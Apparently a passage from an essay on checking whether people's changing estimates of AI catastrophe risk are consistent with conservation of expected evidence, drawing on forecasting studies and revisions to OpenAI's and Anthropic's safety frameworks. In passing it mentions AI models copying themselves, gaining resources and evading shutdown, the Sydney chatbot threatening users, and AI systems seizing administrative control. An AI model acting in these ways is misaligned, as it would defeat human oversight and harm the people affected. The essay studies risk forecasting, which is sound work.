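The next step is to ask him whether a serious incident really would take him from 20% to 70%. He may well say yes, and he then passes the test, because someone who thinks harmless models almost never do serious damage should react about that strongly.

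Suppose he says that serious misbehavior would raise his concern to perhaps 30%. The average of his expected later concern, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is then 18%, which is 2 points below his present 20%. He could remove the gap by lowering his present concern to 18%. He could also keep the 20% and the 30% and be less easily reassured by the other two outcomes, which would have to leave him at about 19.5% on average. Or he could decide that serious misbehavior is much more likely than he said, but he would have to raise its chance from 5% to about 21%. The choice is his, so an auditor who picks the least flattering option for him is guessing.

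Some sets of figures have no solution. If he had given serious misbehavior a 2% chance and split the rest between the other two outcomes in the same proportions, his probability of disaster after seeing serious misbehavior would have to be 149%. If he had given serious misbehavior less than about a 3.2% chance, even certainty of disaster after seeing it would not balance the falls he has already announced.

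Small changes in the inputs can change the result a lot because the calculation divides by a small number. If his 20% was rounded up from 19%, the missing posterior drops from 70% to 50%. If the chance of serious misbehavior is 10%, it drops to about 44%. An auditor who had to guess the chances should try several values and report the range. A podcaster who would go to 55% shouldn't fail because the first calculation came out at 70%, but one who would go only to 25% fails under all of these assumptions.

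Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used the same calculation to screen forecasts in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They asked people worried about AI and skeptics for sets of three probabilities: that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, that some earlier event will occur, and that AI will cause the catastrophe if that event occurs. These determine a fourth, the probability of the catastrophe if the event doesn't occur. In six of the 647 sets, the fourth probability was below zero, and the participants either declined to revise their answers or revised them without fixing the problem. In another seven, it was exactly 0% or 100%, which the researchers took to be a mistake. They dropped all thirteen sets, or 2% of the total.

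Few sets of answers failed, but the test was easy to pass. A set passed if the fourth figure was possible, whether or not the participant would have agreed with it, and the researchers note that random guesses would sometimes pass. Asking the podcaster about his 70% is a harder test.

One participant in the study, under the alias Ume, had a view that satisfies conservation of expected evidence even though an alarming finding would reduce Ume's concern. Ume began with a 60% credence in catastrophe and gave a 6% chance to a finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Ume said that this finding would lower the credence to 3%. Ume thought that evaluators would hardly dare to run such a test in the open, and that a system which openly displayed these abilities without causing a disaster would most likely share human aims. To balance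 this large but unlikely fall, Ume's credence must rise slightly if the finding does not appear, to (60% − 6% × 3%) / 94%, or about 63.6%.

### "Better than I expected"

The analyst's table also shows how concern can fall repeatedly while models keep misbehaving. Suppose that minor misbehavior is the worst that happens for three years running, and that each year's record is independent of the others given whether the danger is real. Her credence that the danger is real falls from 20% to 13.0%, then 8.3%, then 5.1%. She is consistent, because a serious incident would have raised her credence to 60% in the first year, 47% in the second or 35% in the third.

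Her defense is that each year went in a way that was more likely if the models were harmless. By the same reasoning, a serious incident in the fourth year should raise her credence from 5.1% to about 24%, which is higher than where she began. If her credence rises only to 6%, either her view of serious incidents has changed or the earlier falls weren't based on the reasoning she gave.

Anyone can say afterwards that they had expected worse. People also misremember their own forecasts, so a speaker can make the claim sincerely and be wrong. An auditor can check the claim only against an expectation the speaker recorded before the event.

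Even a crude record can be useful, because an outcome that someone thought nearly certain can't reassure them much. If a speaker starts at 20% and gives an outcome a 95% chance, only 5% remains for everything else. At most 5 points of the 20 can lie in that remainder, so at least 15 must lie with the expected outcome. The speaker's credence after it can therefore be no lower than 15/95, or 15.8%. In general,

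lowest possible posterior = (prior − chance of anything else) / chance of the outcome.

If a speaker's concern starts at 20% and they gave the AI's observed behavior a 99% chance beforehand, their concern can consistently fall no lower than 19.2%. If they gave that behavior a chance of 80% or less, their concern could consistently fall all the way to zero, so the limit can't rule out any decline.

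Suppose a columnist with a 20% credence wrote in January that this year's models would "almost certainly" embarrass their makers in small ways and do nothing worse. If that happens, and in December he says his credence has halved because things went better than he feared, his January column is evidence against that defense. If he had written that he expected a serious attack by autumn, the defense would be reasonable. If he wrote nothing, he may still have expected worse, so the auditor should record that the defense couldn't be checked and count it neither for him nor against him.

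Some worried participants in the 2023 study used this defense, citing events during the project. Over two months, six of the eleven lowered their credence in catastrophe and none raised it. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. One went from 25% to 20% because the seriousness of the response "has exceeded my (fairly high) expectations". Another went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public discussion had shifted and a slowdown now seemed more achievable.

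The limit also constrains what these people could have believed beforehand. A consistent person whose estimate falls from 60% to 30% can have given at most a 57% chance to seeing what they saw, and only that much if anything else would have made them certain of catastrophe. For the fall from 25% to 20%, the maximum is about 94%, which rules out very little. Six falls and no rises could still come from one surprisingly good spring, because the participants were all following the same news.

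Rosenberg and colleagues see a tension here. The worried participants had often said that adopting particular policies would change their estimates little, yet a few changed them a lot because policymakers were paying attention. This may mean that people predict their own reactions badly. The mismatch isn't conclusive, though, since the questions were about particular policies by 2030 and the news was about a general change in how seriously people took the problem.

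### When a disaster lowers concern

A *warning shot* is an AI accident or attack that falls short of the feared catastrophe but is bad enough to alert people to it. One would expect it to raise concern. The 2023 study asked about an extreme version, in which AI causes two disasters by 2030. The first kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion in damage within three days. The second, no more than three years later, kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion in damage, also within three days.

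The researchers asked this question twice, first recommending about ten minutes for the answer and later about an hour. The table below gives the worried group's answers, with medians in the first three rows.

| Worried participants | Ten-minute version | One-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of both events by 2030 | 9% | 5% |
| Credence in existential catastrophe if they happen | 37% | 17% |
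| Credence in existential catastrophe if they don't | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| Would become more concerned | 6 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Would become less concerned | 2 of 8 | 4 of 7 |

With an hour to think, the median participant gave a lower probability of catastrophe if AI had killed a great many people than if it hadn't. Researchers at the institute attribute this mostly to participants expecting that deaths on that scale would make AI companies, governments and the public take the danger seriously while there was still time to act.

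The result is fragile. Among the seven people who answered the longer version, four would have become less concerned and three more concerned, and their credences after the two disasters ranged from 6% to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the median may not be very helpful and cite the reversal as a reason to doubt how robust such forecasts are. Some worried experts find warning shots reassuring, and they have an intelligible reason, but this isn't true of worried experts in general. Most of the skeptics would have become more concerned, and in the longer version their median rose from 0.1% to 1.3% if the disasters happened.

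The reason is easier to see if we separate the danger of the systems from the danger to the world. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI will be dangerous unless people act. She expects a warning shot with 25% probability if AI is dangerous and 5% if it isn't. She also thinks dangerous AI would lead to catastrophe 60% of the time without a warning shot but only 20% of the time after one, because people would act, and that harmless AI would never lead to catastrophe.

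Her overall credence in catastrophe is 20%. A warning shot, which has a 13% chance, raises her credence that AI is dangerous from 40% to 77% but lowers her credence in catastrophe to 77% × 20%, or 15.4%. Without a warning shot, her credence in catastrophe rises slightly, to 20.7%. The weighted average is 13% × 15.4% + 87% × 20.7%, which is 20%.

Her disaster is therefore bad news about AI but good news about the future, as the Hugging Face break-in was for Odell. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a question about what a person would believe "conditional on" an event is ambiguous. It can refer to the effect of the event alone, or to everything the person would infer from living in a world where it had happened. They think most of their participants answered in the second sense.

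Anyone who takes this line has to accept that quiet years should worry them a little. A commentator who says that a warning shot would reassure him because it would wake people up, and who also says that the absence of warning shots reassures him, fails the first check just as Marsh does. They also have to accept that concern should rise if a warning shot happens and nobody acts, because the reason for comfort is gone. The forecaster's credence that AI is dangerous would still be 77%, but the chance of catastrophe if it is would return to 60%, so her concern should rise to about 46%. If she stays at 15% after governments have done nothing, the expected response can't be what reassures her.

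### A different kind of warning shot

The institute's separate study of expert forecasts suggests the opposite. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed specialists to find events that would most change their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which averaged 17%. One was an "administrative disempowerment" warning shot by 2030. It would occur if AI systems in some country did any one of several things, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for more than a year, keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or longer.

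The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if such an event happened than if it didn't. This group appears to have overlapped substantially with the worried participants in the 2023 study, so a difference in general outlook probably doesn't explain the result.

The kind of harm may be the explanation. Mass deaths are hard to ignore, and a country can still respond after a three-day disaster. The administrative events mostly have to last for months to qualify, and by then the country has already failed to put them right. They also involve control over money, elections and movement, which people would need in order to respond. The institute's researchers similarly suggest that the experts may have expected little useful reaction to this kind of event or thought it especially hard to recover from.

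The superforecasters in the same study also took into account how people respond to AI disasters. The question they found most informative was about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response. Because this wording excludes cases where a disaster prompts people to act effectively, it comes closer to measuring the danger itself.

The difference could also come from how the researchers collected and combined the answers. Only four to six experts answered each question, and they answered different sets, so McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the whole group's 17% by the average ratio by which an event changed its respondents' estimates. The results aren't any single person's posteriors, so an auditor can't run the first check on them. The study also relied partly on very quick forecasts. In the 2023 study, quick answers also pointed upward, and the median reversed only when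 people spent longer on the question, so some of the apparent disagreement between the studies may come from how long people thought.

An outcome set with a single entry for "warning shot" is too coarse for auditing someone who has discussed different kinds of warning shot. A commentator could, without contradiction, worry less after an AI-caused industrial disaster that led to strict new rules, and much more after an AI system locked thousands of people out of their bank accounts for a year and nobody could reverse it. These reactions look arbitrary if the auditor codes both events only as warning shots, so the outcome set needs to distinguish events by the kind of harm and by whether anyone responded.

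## Checking whether anything could have raised concern

An auditor rarely has the detailed records that the first check needs, so they will usually have to rely on the second. For this, they check whether the speaker had allowed that some observation would worry them more, before the event that seems to have reassured them. Most of the work is searching the record and grading what turns up.

### Searching and grading

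The search should stop at the moment the event became public, since later remarks count for much less.

People seldom announce what would change their minds, so the auditor has to look for less direct remarks, such as "Come back to me when one of these things does it outside a lab." A flat prediction, such as "no company will ever give a model that much access", also counts if the speaker offered it as a reason for calm, because that reason would be gone if the prediction failed. A remark like "we should pause if a model copies itself" describes a policy and doesn't show that the speaker's credence would rise, though it is a good place for the auditor to keep reading.

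| Grade | Invented example | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and dated | "If an evaluator reports by the end of 2027 that a model copied itself to an outside server, I'll go from 10% to 20%." | See whether it happened and compare the reaction with the promise |
| Vague | "I'd take this seriously after a real warning shot." | Ask which past events would have counted |
| Absent | Nothing in 14 interviews and 60 newsletters | Report how large the search was and conclude little |

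A statement is specific if two strangers, given the statement and the news, would agree on whether the event had happened. It is dated if it sets a deadline. Odell, the invented newsletter writer, said that he would raise his estimate to one in five if a lab hid an escape for months. That specifies the event and the size of the change but sets no deadline, so no number of years without a hidden escape would oblige him to worry less. With a deadline, the auditor can predict that concern should rise if the event happens by then and fall if it doesn't.

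Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* describes the vague standard well. People who dismiss AI deception as theoretical often say they will care once there is a warning shot. Gwern replies that "warning shot" is a conclusion, so they are only promising to be convinced "by an event which convinces me of that risk". An early attempt at deception by a weak model will look inept and perhaps funny. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users. Some people saw an easily patched bug, and others turned the threats into songs and jokes. Gwern sees the same habit in arguments about nuclear war, where people wait for a "real warning shot" without specifying what would count, and asks whether even a tactical nuclear weapon hitting Kiev would.

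Gwern goes too far in suggesting that the idea of a warning shot is inherently circular. Forecasters can define one by deaths and dollars of damage, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. But the complaint is fair when someone leaves the term undefined, because then no observation would oblige them to worry more.

A commentator's silence about what would raise their concern is stronger evidence that they had nothing in mind if someone asked them directly. An evasive reply to a direct question is therefore more informative than silence across many newsletters on other subjects. Suppose half of all commentators whose concern has fallen had some alarming outcome in mind beforehand, and 30% of those would have mentioned it somewhere in the collected record. Finding no mention then lowers the chance that this commentator had one in mind from 50% to 41%. If an interviewer had asked directly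 what would raise their concern, and 90% of those with an answer would have given it, finding no answer would lower the chance to 9%.

### A study that asked in advance

The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues is an example of a good record. It followed 22 people for eight weeks. Eleven were skeptics about AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and look for *cruxes*. A crux was an event, usually one that would be settled by 2030, whose outcome would change a participant's credence in existential catastrophe a lot on average, allowing for how likely the event was. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse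 lasting at least a million years.

The researchers and participants produced about 250 ideas for questions. The researchers put 33 of them to everyone as ten-minute questions and four as hour-long ones. By the end, the skeptics' median credence in catastrophe had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The study mostly failed to bring the two sides together, but it recorded what each side said would change its view, years before most of the answers will be known.

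The crux that would most reduce disagreement between the two sides was whether, by 31 December 2030, the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar project would conclude that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". This crux specified an observer, an observation and a deadline. The table gives it and four others, with each group's median answers.

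| Event by 2030 | Group and starting credence | Chance they gave it | Credence if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds all three abilities | Skeptics, 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | Skeptics, 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Worried, 25% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Three of five named safety researchers say they have halved their estimates | Worried, 25% | 20% | 6% |
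| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical way to keep AI's aims in line with ours | Worried, 25% | 5% | 2% |

The skeptics thought all the warning signs they named were unlikely, and an auditor shouldn't hold that against them. A person with very little concern can only name warning signs that they don't expect to see. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%.

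To show how informative a typical participant's best crux was, the Forecasting Research Institute describes two hypothetical forecasters, each of whom gives a crux a 20% chance. The worried one starts at 25% and would go to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it did not. The skeptic starts at 1% and would go to 3.37% or 0.41%. The averages are

20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 1.2% + 23.8% = 25%

20% × 3.37% + 80% × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%.

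Both match the starting credence, but this isn't evidence that real participants reason so consistently, because the researchers calculated each participant's second figure instead of asking for it.

The worried forecaster's crux is a piece of good news, so that forecaster's concern would rise if the news didn't arrive. An auditor who searches only for frightening events would miss this. A speaker who has named only reassuring events can still pass the second check if they accept that each deadline that passes without one should worry them a little.

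Group medians can mislead here too. On the evaluator question, the worried group's median credence started at 25%, and was 25% if the finding appeared and 22.8% if it did not. One person giving these answers would fail the second check, because their credence could fall but not rise. But the medians come from different people. One member of the group, under the alias Yael, started at 22.9%, gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would have gone to 30.5% with it and 19.4% without it, which gives a weighted average of 22.9%.

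Even this record has gaps. Each side's most informative crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That crux is specific and dated, and it may be sensible, since respected colleagues usually change their minds for a reason. But if everyone in a group is waiting to see whether the others change their minds, nobody has named a fact about AI that would change their own. A skeptic under the alias James objected that models might show the three abilities only in a "Yes, but only barely" form. He may be right, but the objection gives anyone who dislikes the eventual finding a way to discount it. The worried participants also disagreed about whether such a finding should raise or lower concern, since some thought it would be reassuring if an evaluator caught these abilities by 2030.

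*Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 under the title *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, according to the journal record in Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. None of the five events in the table had clearly happened by early October 2026, and the deadline for all of them is about 2030. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to the evaluator question, but that question requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things, and none appears to have done so. Paul Christiano, one of the five named researchers, spoke of "meaningful risk" in 2026, but that doesn't show whether his estimate has halved.

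### "Nothing would move me" and "I never said"

Some participants said in advance that an event would make no difference to them. The Forecasting Research Institute records that a skeptic under the alias Eve, who had a 3% credence in catastrophe, gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack causing at least a hundred deaths or injuries before 2030, and would have stayed at 3% if it happened. Eve therefore can't later treat the absence of such an attack as a reason to be less concerned.

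The answers to six of the questions would not have changed the median participant's view in either group. One of the six was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models seeking the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. Ume, one of the worried participants, expected to "not update much" because such examples are easy to produce.

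A person who says that nothing could raise their concern about AI violates conservation of expected evidence only if the same kind of event has lowered it. For example, if a columnist says that no test result could worry him and then cites a clean test as a reason to relax, his own statements show the violation without any calculation.

A columnist who says that misbehavior "wouldn't move" him may be rounding. Suppose his credence is 20%, he thinks misbehavior is 95% likely, and he would go to 13.3% after a clean result. To balance that drop, misbehavior has to raise his credence only to 20.35%, and few people would notice or report a change of about a third of a percentage point. Before failing him, the auditor should ask how likely he thought the clean result was.

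"I never said" should be grouped with the other missing data. A refusal to allow any rise in concern and a search that found nothing can look alike on a coding sheet, so they need separate codes.

### Safety frameworks as advance statements

AI companies have said more than most individuals about what would alarm them, because their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one calls for. These capability thresholds show what a company thought should alarm it on a known date. They describe what a model can do, not how likely the company thinks harm is, so either could change without the other.

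OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, included a "Critical" threshold for persuasion. According to the wording quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would reach this threshold if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. That is fairly specific, though "almost anyone" would be hard to test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

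Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three areas of capability and no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI said the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not meet it. According to thezvi, some persuasion risks do need a response from society as a whole, but such a response could not handle a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Others praised the new version for its clearer risk categories and stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication. The Decoder notes, however, that OpenAI placed autonomous replication among its "Research Categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests.

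OpenAI removed its specific persuasion threshold from the framework in April 2025. An auditor should judge a company by the version of its framework in force at the time of an event. If a model were extraordinarily persuasive in 2026, OpenAI could treat this as outside the framework without contradicting its current text, and only the 2023 text would show that the company had once called it critical. The removal alone doesn't show how close any model had come to critical, which was the highest level, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI removed the threshold because a model was about to reach it.

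By contrast, OpenAI kept cybersecurity as a category, a model approached its top level, and the company said so before release. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called version 2's "High" threshold for cyber capabilities vague and its "Critical" one extremely high. Sixteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra.

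### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to comply.

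Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the requirement to pause. Version 3.1 followed in April and clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, so in under three years pausing had gone from a requirement to an option. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, lists what the whole industry should do at each threshold and explains that the company can't commit to following the list on its own. It does make some commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

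Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think this amounts to breaking a promise, and that some now regard any safety commitment from an AI company as worthless. The timing gives this charge some support. Anthropic's change log (2026) shows that on 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. The earlier policy had two such thresholds, and the lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Under the July 2026 text, models would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to have plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. Similarly, in May 2025 the company first applied a security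 standard to its models and also excluded more kinds of insider threat from it.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the February rewrite. The first is that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The second is that the political climate had turned against regulation, and the third is that no company could meet the higher-level requirements alone. Version 3.4 adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened. Firstpost reports a company statement that also cited "heightened competition".

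A coder should enter version 3.0 in the policy row, not as a fall in concern, because none of these reasons is that AI now looks safer. The first reason also matters for the grading, because a threshold that seemed specific in 2023 turned out to be vague once models came near it.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. A well-meaning company would also discover a threshold's flaws when it first had to apply it, so revisions would cluster near thresholds either way. Their direction is more informative. If every revision near a threshold had loosened it, an outsider could have predicted the direction of the next one. Anthropic's log is mixed. In March 2025 the company added a new threshold for weapons development by state programs, and since February 2026 it has required regular public reports on risk, whether or not a model crosses a threshold. But the company loosened its commitment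 to pause, which was the commitment with the highest cost to it.

Both companies called their frameworks living documents from early on, so revising them is less of a betrayal. But this also makes the frameworks weaker as advance statements of what would raise concern, because a company that can rewrite its warning criteria can always avoid meeting them.

### Questions for a speaker who has named nothing

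If the search finds nothing, the auditor can ask the speaker what would raise their concern. The answers can't show what the speaker would have said before a past event, but they record the speaker's view before the next one.

1. What could happen in the next two years that would raise your credence in this claim, and to what figure? Gwern would add a question about what the event would look like at first, when it might still be clumsy or funny.
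2. Who would have to report it, and what would make you dismiss the report?
3. How likely do you think it is? Suppose the speaker is at 10%, gives the event a 10% chance, and would go to 30%. If the two years pass without it, the theorem takes them to 7.8%. A speaker who is then at 3% needs to say what else happened.
4. Has anything since 2023 already met your description? If so, did your credence go up?
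5. If nothing could raise it, what lowered it?

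## Declines that a consistent reasoner would also show

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that steady movement in one direction is a very unreliable sign of irrationality. Lewis quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the theorem, mocking people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Suppose a columnist's concern about AI falls from 20% to 17%, then 13%, then 9%. A reader could have guessed the third fall from the first two, and may feel that the columnist should have gone straight to 9%. But the theorem constrains only the average of the possible changes, as it did for the analyst who expected a sixth success.

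### Predictable directions

Joe Carlsmith, an AI risk researcher then at Open Philanthropy, makes the same point in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure that Trump won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the question, is 99% sure that their credence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it will drop to zero keeps the average at 99%.

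Less decisive evidence works the same way. Lewis imagines giving Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election five months before the vote. The next piece of news will probably favor Macron, because he will probably win and news usually favors the eventual winner. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. The expected forecast stays at 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad.

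Someone with a 20% credence in an AI disaster should think that learning the whole truth would have an 80% chance of lowering that credence to zero and a 20% chance of raising it to 100%. Partial information is also usually more likely to lower the credence than to raise it, so a person who thinks a disaster is unlikely should generally consider it likely that they will worry less as they learn more.

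Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, another AI researcher, with a good example of an exception. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will see a sign at the one-mile mark. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her credence in dying is 8%. If she passes the mark and sees no sign, it rises to 10%, and if she sees the sign, it falls to zero. The weighted average is 80% × 10% + 20% × 0% = 8%. She is therefore 80% sure that she will soon be more worried about dying, even though she expects to survive.

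Grace's other example also includes the decline. A driver plans a long trip for 3 pm, but there is a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. As 3 pm approaches and nothing stops the trip, the driver's credence in having an accident that day rises a little. On the road it falls again, because fewer miles remain. Carlsmith thinks some sensible views about AI follow this pattern. A person who expects very capable AI to arrive, and probably to be safe, should grow more worried as it arrives and less worried once the dangerous period is over.

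### Danger that passes with time

The most common innocent decline happens without any news. Lewis describes questions about whether something will happen before a certain date, such as whether a head of state will die in office or a war will break out. Each uneventful week leaves less time for it, so forecasters regularly lower their estimates a little. A forecaster who anticipated these declines by going straight to zero would be overconfident.

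Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an AI disaster within 25 years, spread evenly so that each five-year period gets 4%. If the first period passes without a disaster, that 4% is ruled out and 96% of the original probability remains. Disaster in the next 20 years makes up 16 of those 96 points, so its probability is now 16/96, or 16.7%.

| Quiet periods so far | Points that still lead to disaster | Points remaining | Credence |
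|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 16 | 96 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 92 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 88 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 84 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 80 | 0% |

The forecaster's credence falls five times in a row, by slightly more each time, yet the forecaster is consistent at every step. At the start, for example, there is a 4% chance that the disaster happens in the first period and raises the credence to 100%, and a 96% chance that it doesn't and the credence falls to 16.7%. The expected credence is therefore 4% × 100% + 96% × 16.7% ≈ 20%, which is the starting credence. If the claim is about human extinction, nobody would be left to record the rise, so any record that people can read will contain only the falls.

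This explanation holds only under two conditions, which an auditor can check. First, the claim must have a fixed end date, because a window such as "the next ten years" moves with the calendar and quiet years don't shorten it. Second, the speaker must have placed enough of the danger in the years that have passed. Suppose a commentator gives 20% to a disaster before 2100 but only 1% to one in the next two years. After two quiet years, his credence should be 19/99, or 19.2%. For the quiet years alone to lower it to 10%, he must have begun with about an 11% chance of disaster in those two years, since (20 − 11.1)/(100 − 11.1) is 10%. If he was saying at the time that the danger lay decades away, two quiet years can't explain why his concern halved.

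### How far a credence can move

The theorem also limits how probable a large change can be. Suppose a speaker has credence p, and q is the chance that her credence will at some point reach at least x times p. She writes down her credence the first time this happens, or on some final date if it never does. Because the theorem holds at every update, the average of the numbers she might write down is p. The cases in which her credence reaches xp contribute at least q × xp to that average, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So q × xp is at most p, and q is at most 1/x.

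A credence therefore has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study finished with a median of 0.12%. An individual with that credence can assign at most a 12% chance to ever reaching 1%.

Falls have a different limit because a fall in the credence that a disaster will happen is a rise in the credence that it won't. When someone's credence in disaster falls from 20% to 2%, their credence in safety rises from 80% to 98%, so the chance of such a fall is at most 80/98, or about 82%. In general, the chance that a credence of p will ever fall to y is at most (1 − p)/(1 − y).

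| Credence now | Later credence | Greatest consistent chance of getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1% | 12% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 2% | 82% |
| 60% | 30% | 57% |
| 90% | 9% | 11% |

A consistent reasoner who puts the chance of disaster at 20% could be 82% confident of later lowering it to 2%, provided the other 18% of cases would make them certain of disaster. The limit is much tighter for people who start out nearly sure of disaster. Carlsmith notes that someone at 99.99% must give less than a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%. But even a fall from 90% to 9% doesn't show motivated reasoning on its own, because a consistent reasoner can come across evidence they had thought unlikely.

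### Finding that the earlier estimate was wrong

Carlsmith broke one of these limits himself, by becoming more concerned. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance to the development of the kind of advanced AI that could cause one, which implies a risk of only about 8% if such AI exists. He soon realized that he would be much more frightened than that if he were facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he more than doubled his estimate. By his earlier figures, he should have given at most a 50% chance to an increase that large.

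He isn't sure whether new evidence justified the change, and he thinks the better response may be to say "oops" and try to be more accurate. A person who keeps an old estimate just to stay consistent would prolong the mistake. He gives the same advice to people who are nearly certain of doom and then see signs of hope.

He also warns against treating every number a person says as a considered credence. In his example, someone presses a friend for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The friend says one in 10⁵⁰, and then, on reflection, one in 10⁴⁰. Someone who actually held the first credence should have thought a change to the second almost impossible, but the friend was making the numbers up to end the conversation.

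A speaker whose concern has fallen can also fairly say "oops", but should be able to say what the mistake was and correct whatever else depended on it. If Odell decides that he misunderstood how the agents in the Hugging Face break-in worked, he needs to recheck the reassuring conclusions he drew from the same misunderstanding. Repeated corrections in the same direction deserve more suspicion. If each correction was equally likely to raise or lower his concern, five falls in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time, though a single early exaggeration could explain them all.

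### Thinking again about old information

The theorem assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know, which nobody has done. Lewis points out that a forecast can improve through further thought alone. A commentator might spend a weekend thinking through a scenario she has feared for years and find that it depends on two steps she considers unlikely. Her concern would then fall without any new evidence.

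A consistent reasoner may become less concerned about AI after thinking it through, but before she started, she shouldn't have expected her concern to fall on average. If she could predict that an hour of thought would reassure her, she already had a reason to be less worried. Others can also check her reasoning. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Abram Demski imagines someone who badly wants 8 + 8 to equal 12. That person may avoid doing the sum, but if they do it, they will find it hard to make basic arithmetic give the answer they want. A speaker who claims to have thought the matter through can therefore help their case by publishing the reasoning.

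A person's level of concern can also vary from day to day. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others he has trouble taking the argument for disaster seriously. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their answers depend on which part that is. If an auditor compares two statements a commentator made a year apart, an apparent decline in concern may reflect this daily variation.

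### Evidence that someone else selected

Developers choose which test results to publish, and readers choose what to read. Suppose that the engineer's colleagues publish 40% of their clean results and none of their bad ones. An outsider who shares her views about how models behave, including the 20% prior, knows this policy and knows that a test took place. There is a 75% chance of a clean result, so there is a 30% chance that the outsider will see a report. The report would lower the outsider's credence to 13.3%, exactly as the clean result lowered the engineer's. Silence has a 70% chance and should raise the credence to 22.9%, since

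30% × 13.3% + 70% × 22.9% = 4% + 16% = 20%.

An outsider who accepts the report's reassurance but ignores the silence has an expected credence of 30% × 13.3% + 70% × 20% = 18%, down from 20%. After many such tests, this person's concern will drift downward even if every published report is true. The cause is innocent, since silence is easy to overlook, but the decline isn't a consistent response to the evidence.

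The same example shows how critics can overuse the principle. A clean report lowers the credence from 20% to 13.3% even though this company would never publish a bad result, so a critic would be wrong to say that its clean reports tell us nothing. As Demski puts it, "yes" requires only the possibility of silence. When he is awake, he can check whether he is dreaming and reliably find that he isn't. The check is a good one even though he never gets the answer "dreaming", because he hardly ever thinks to check during a dream.

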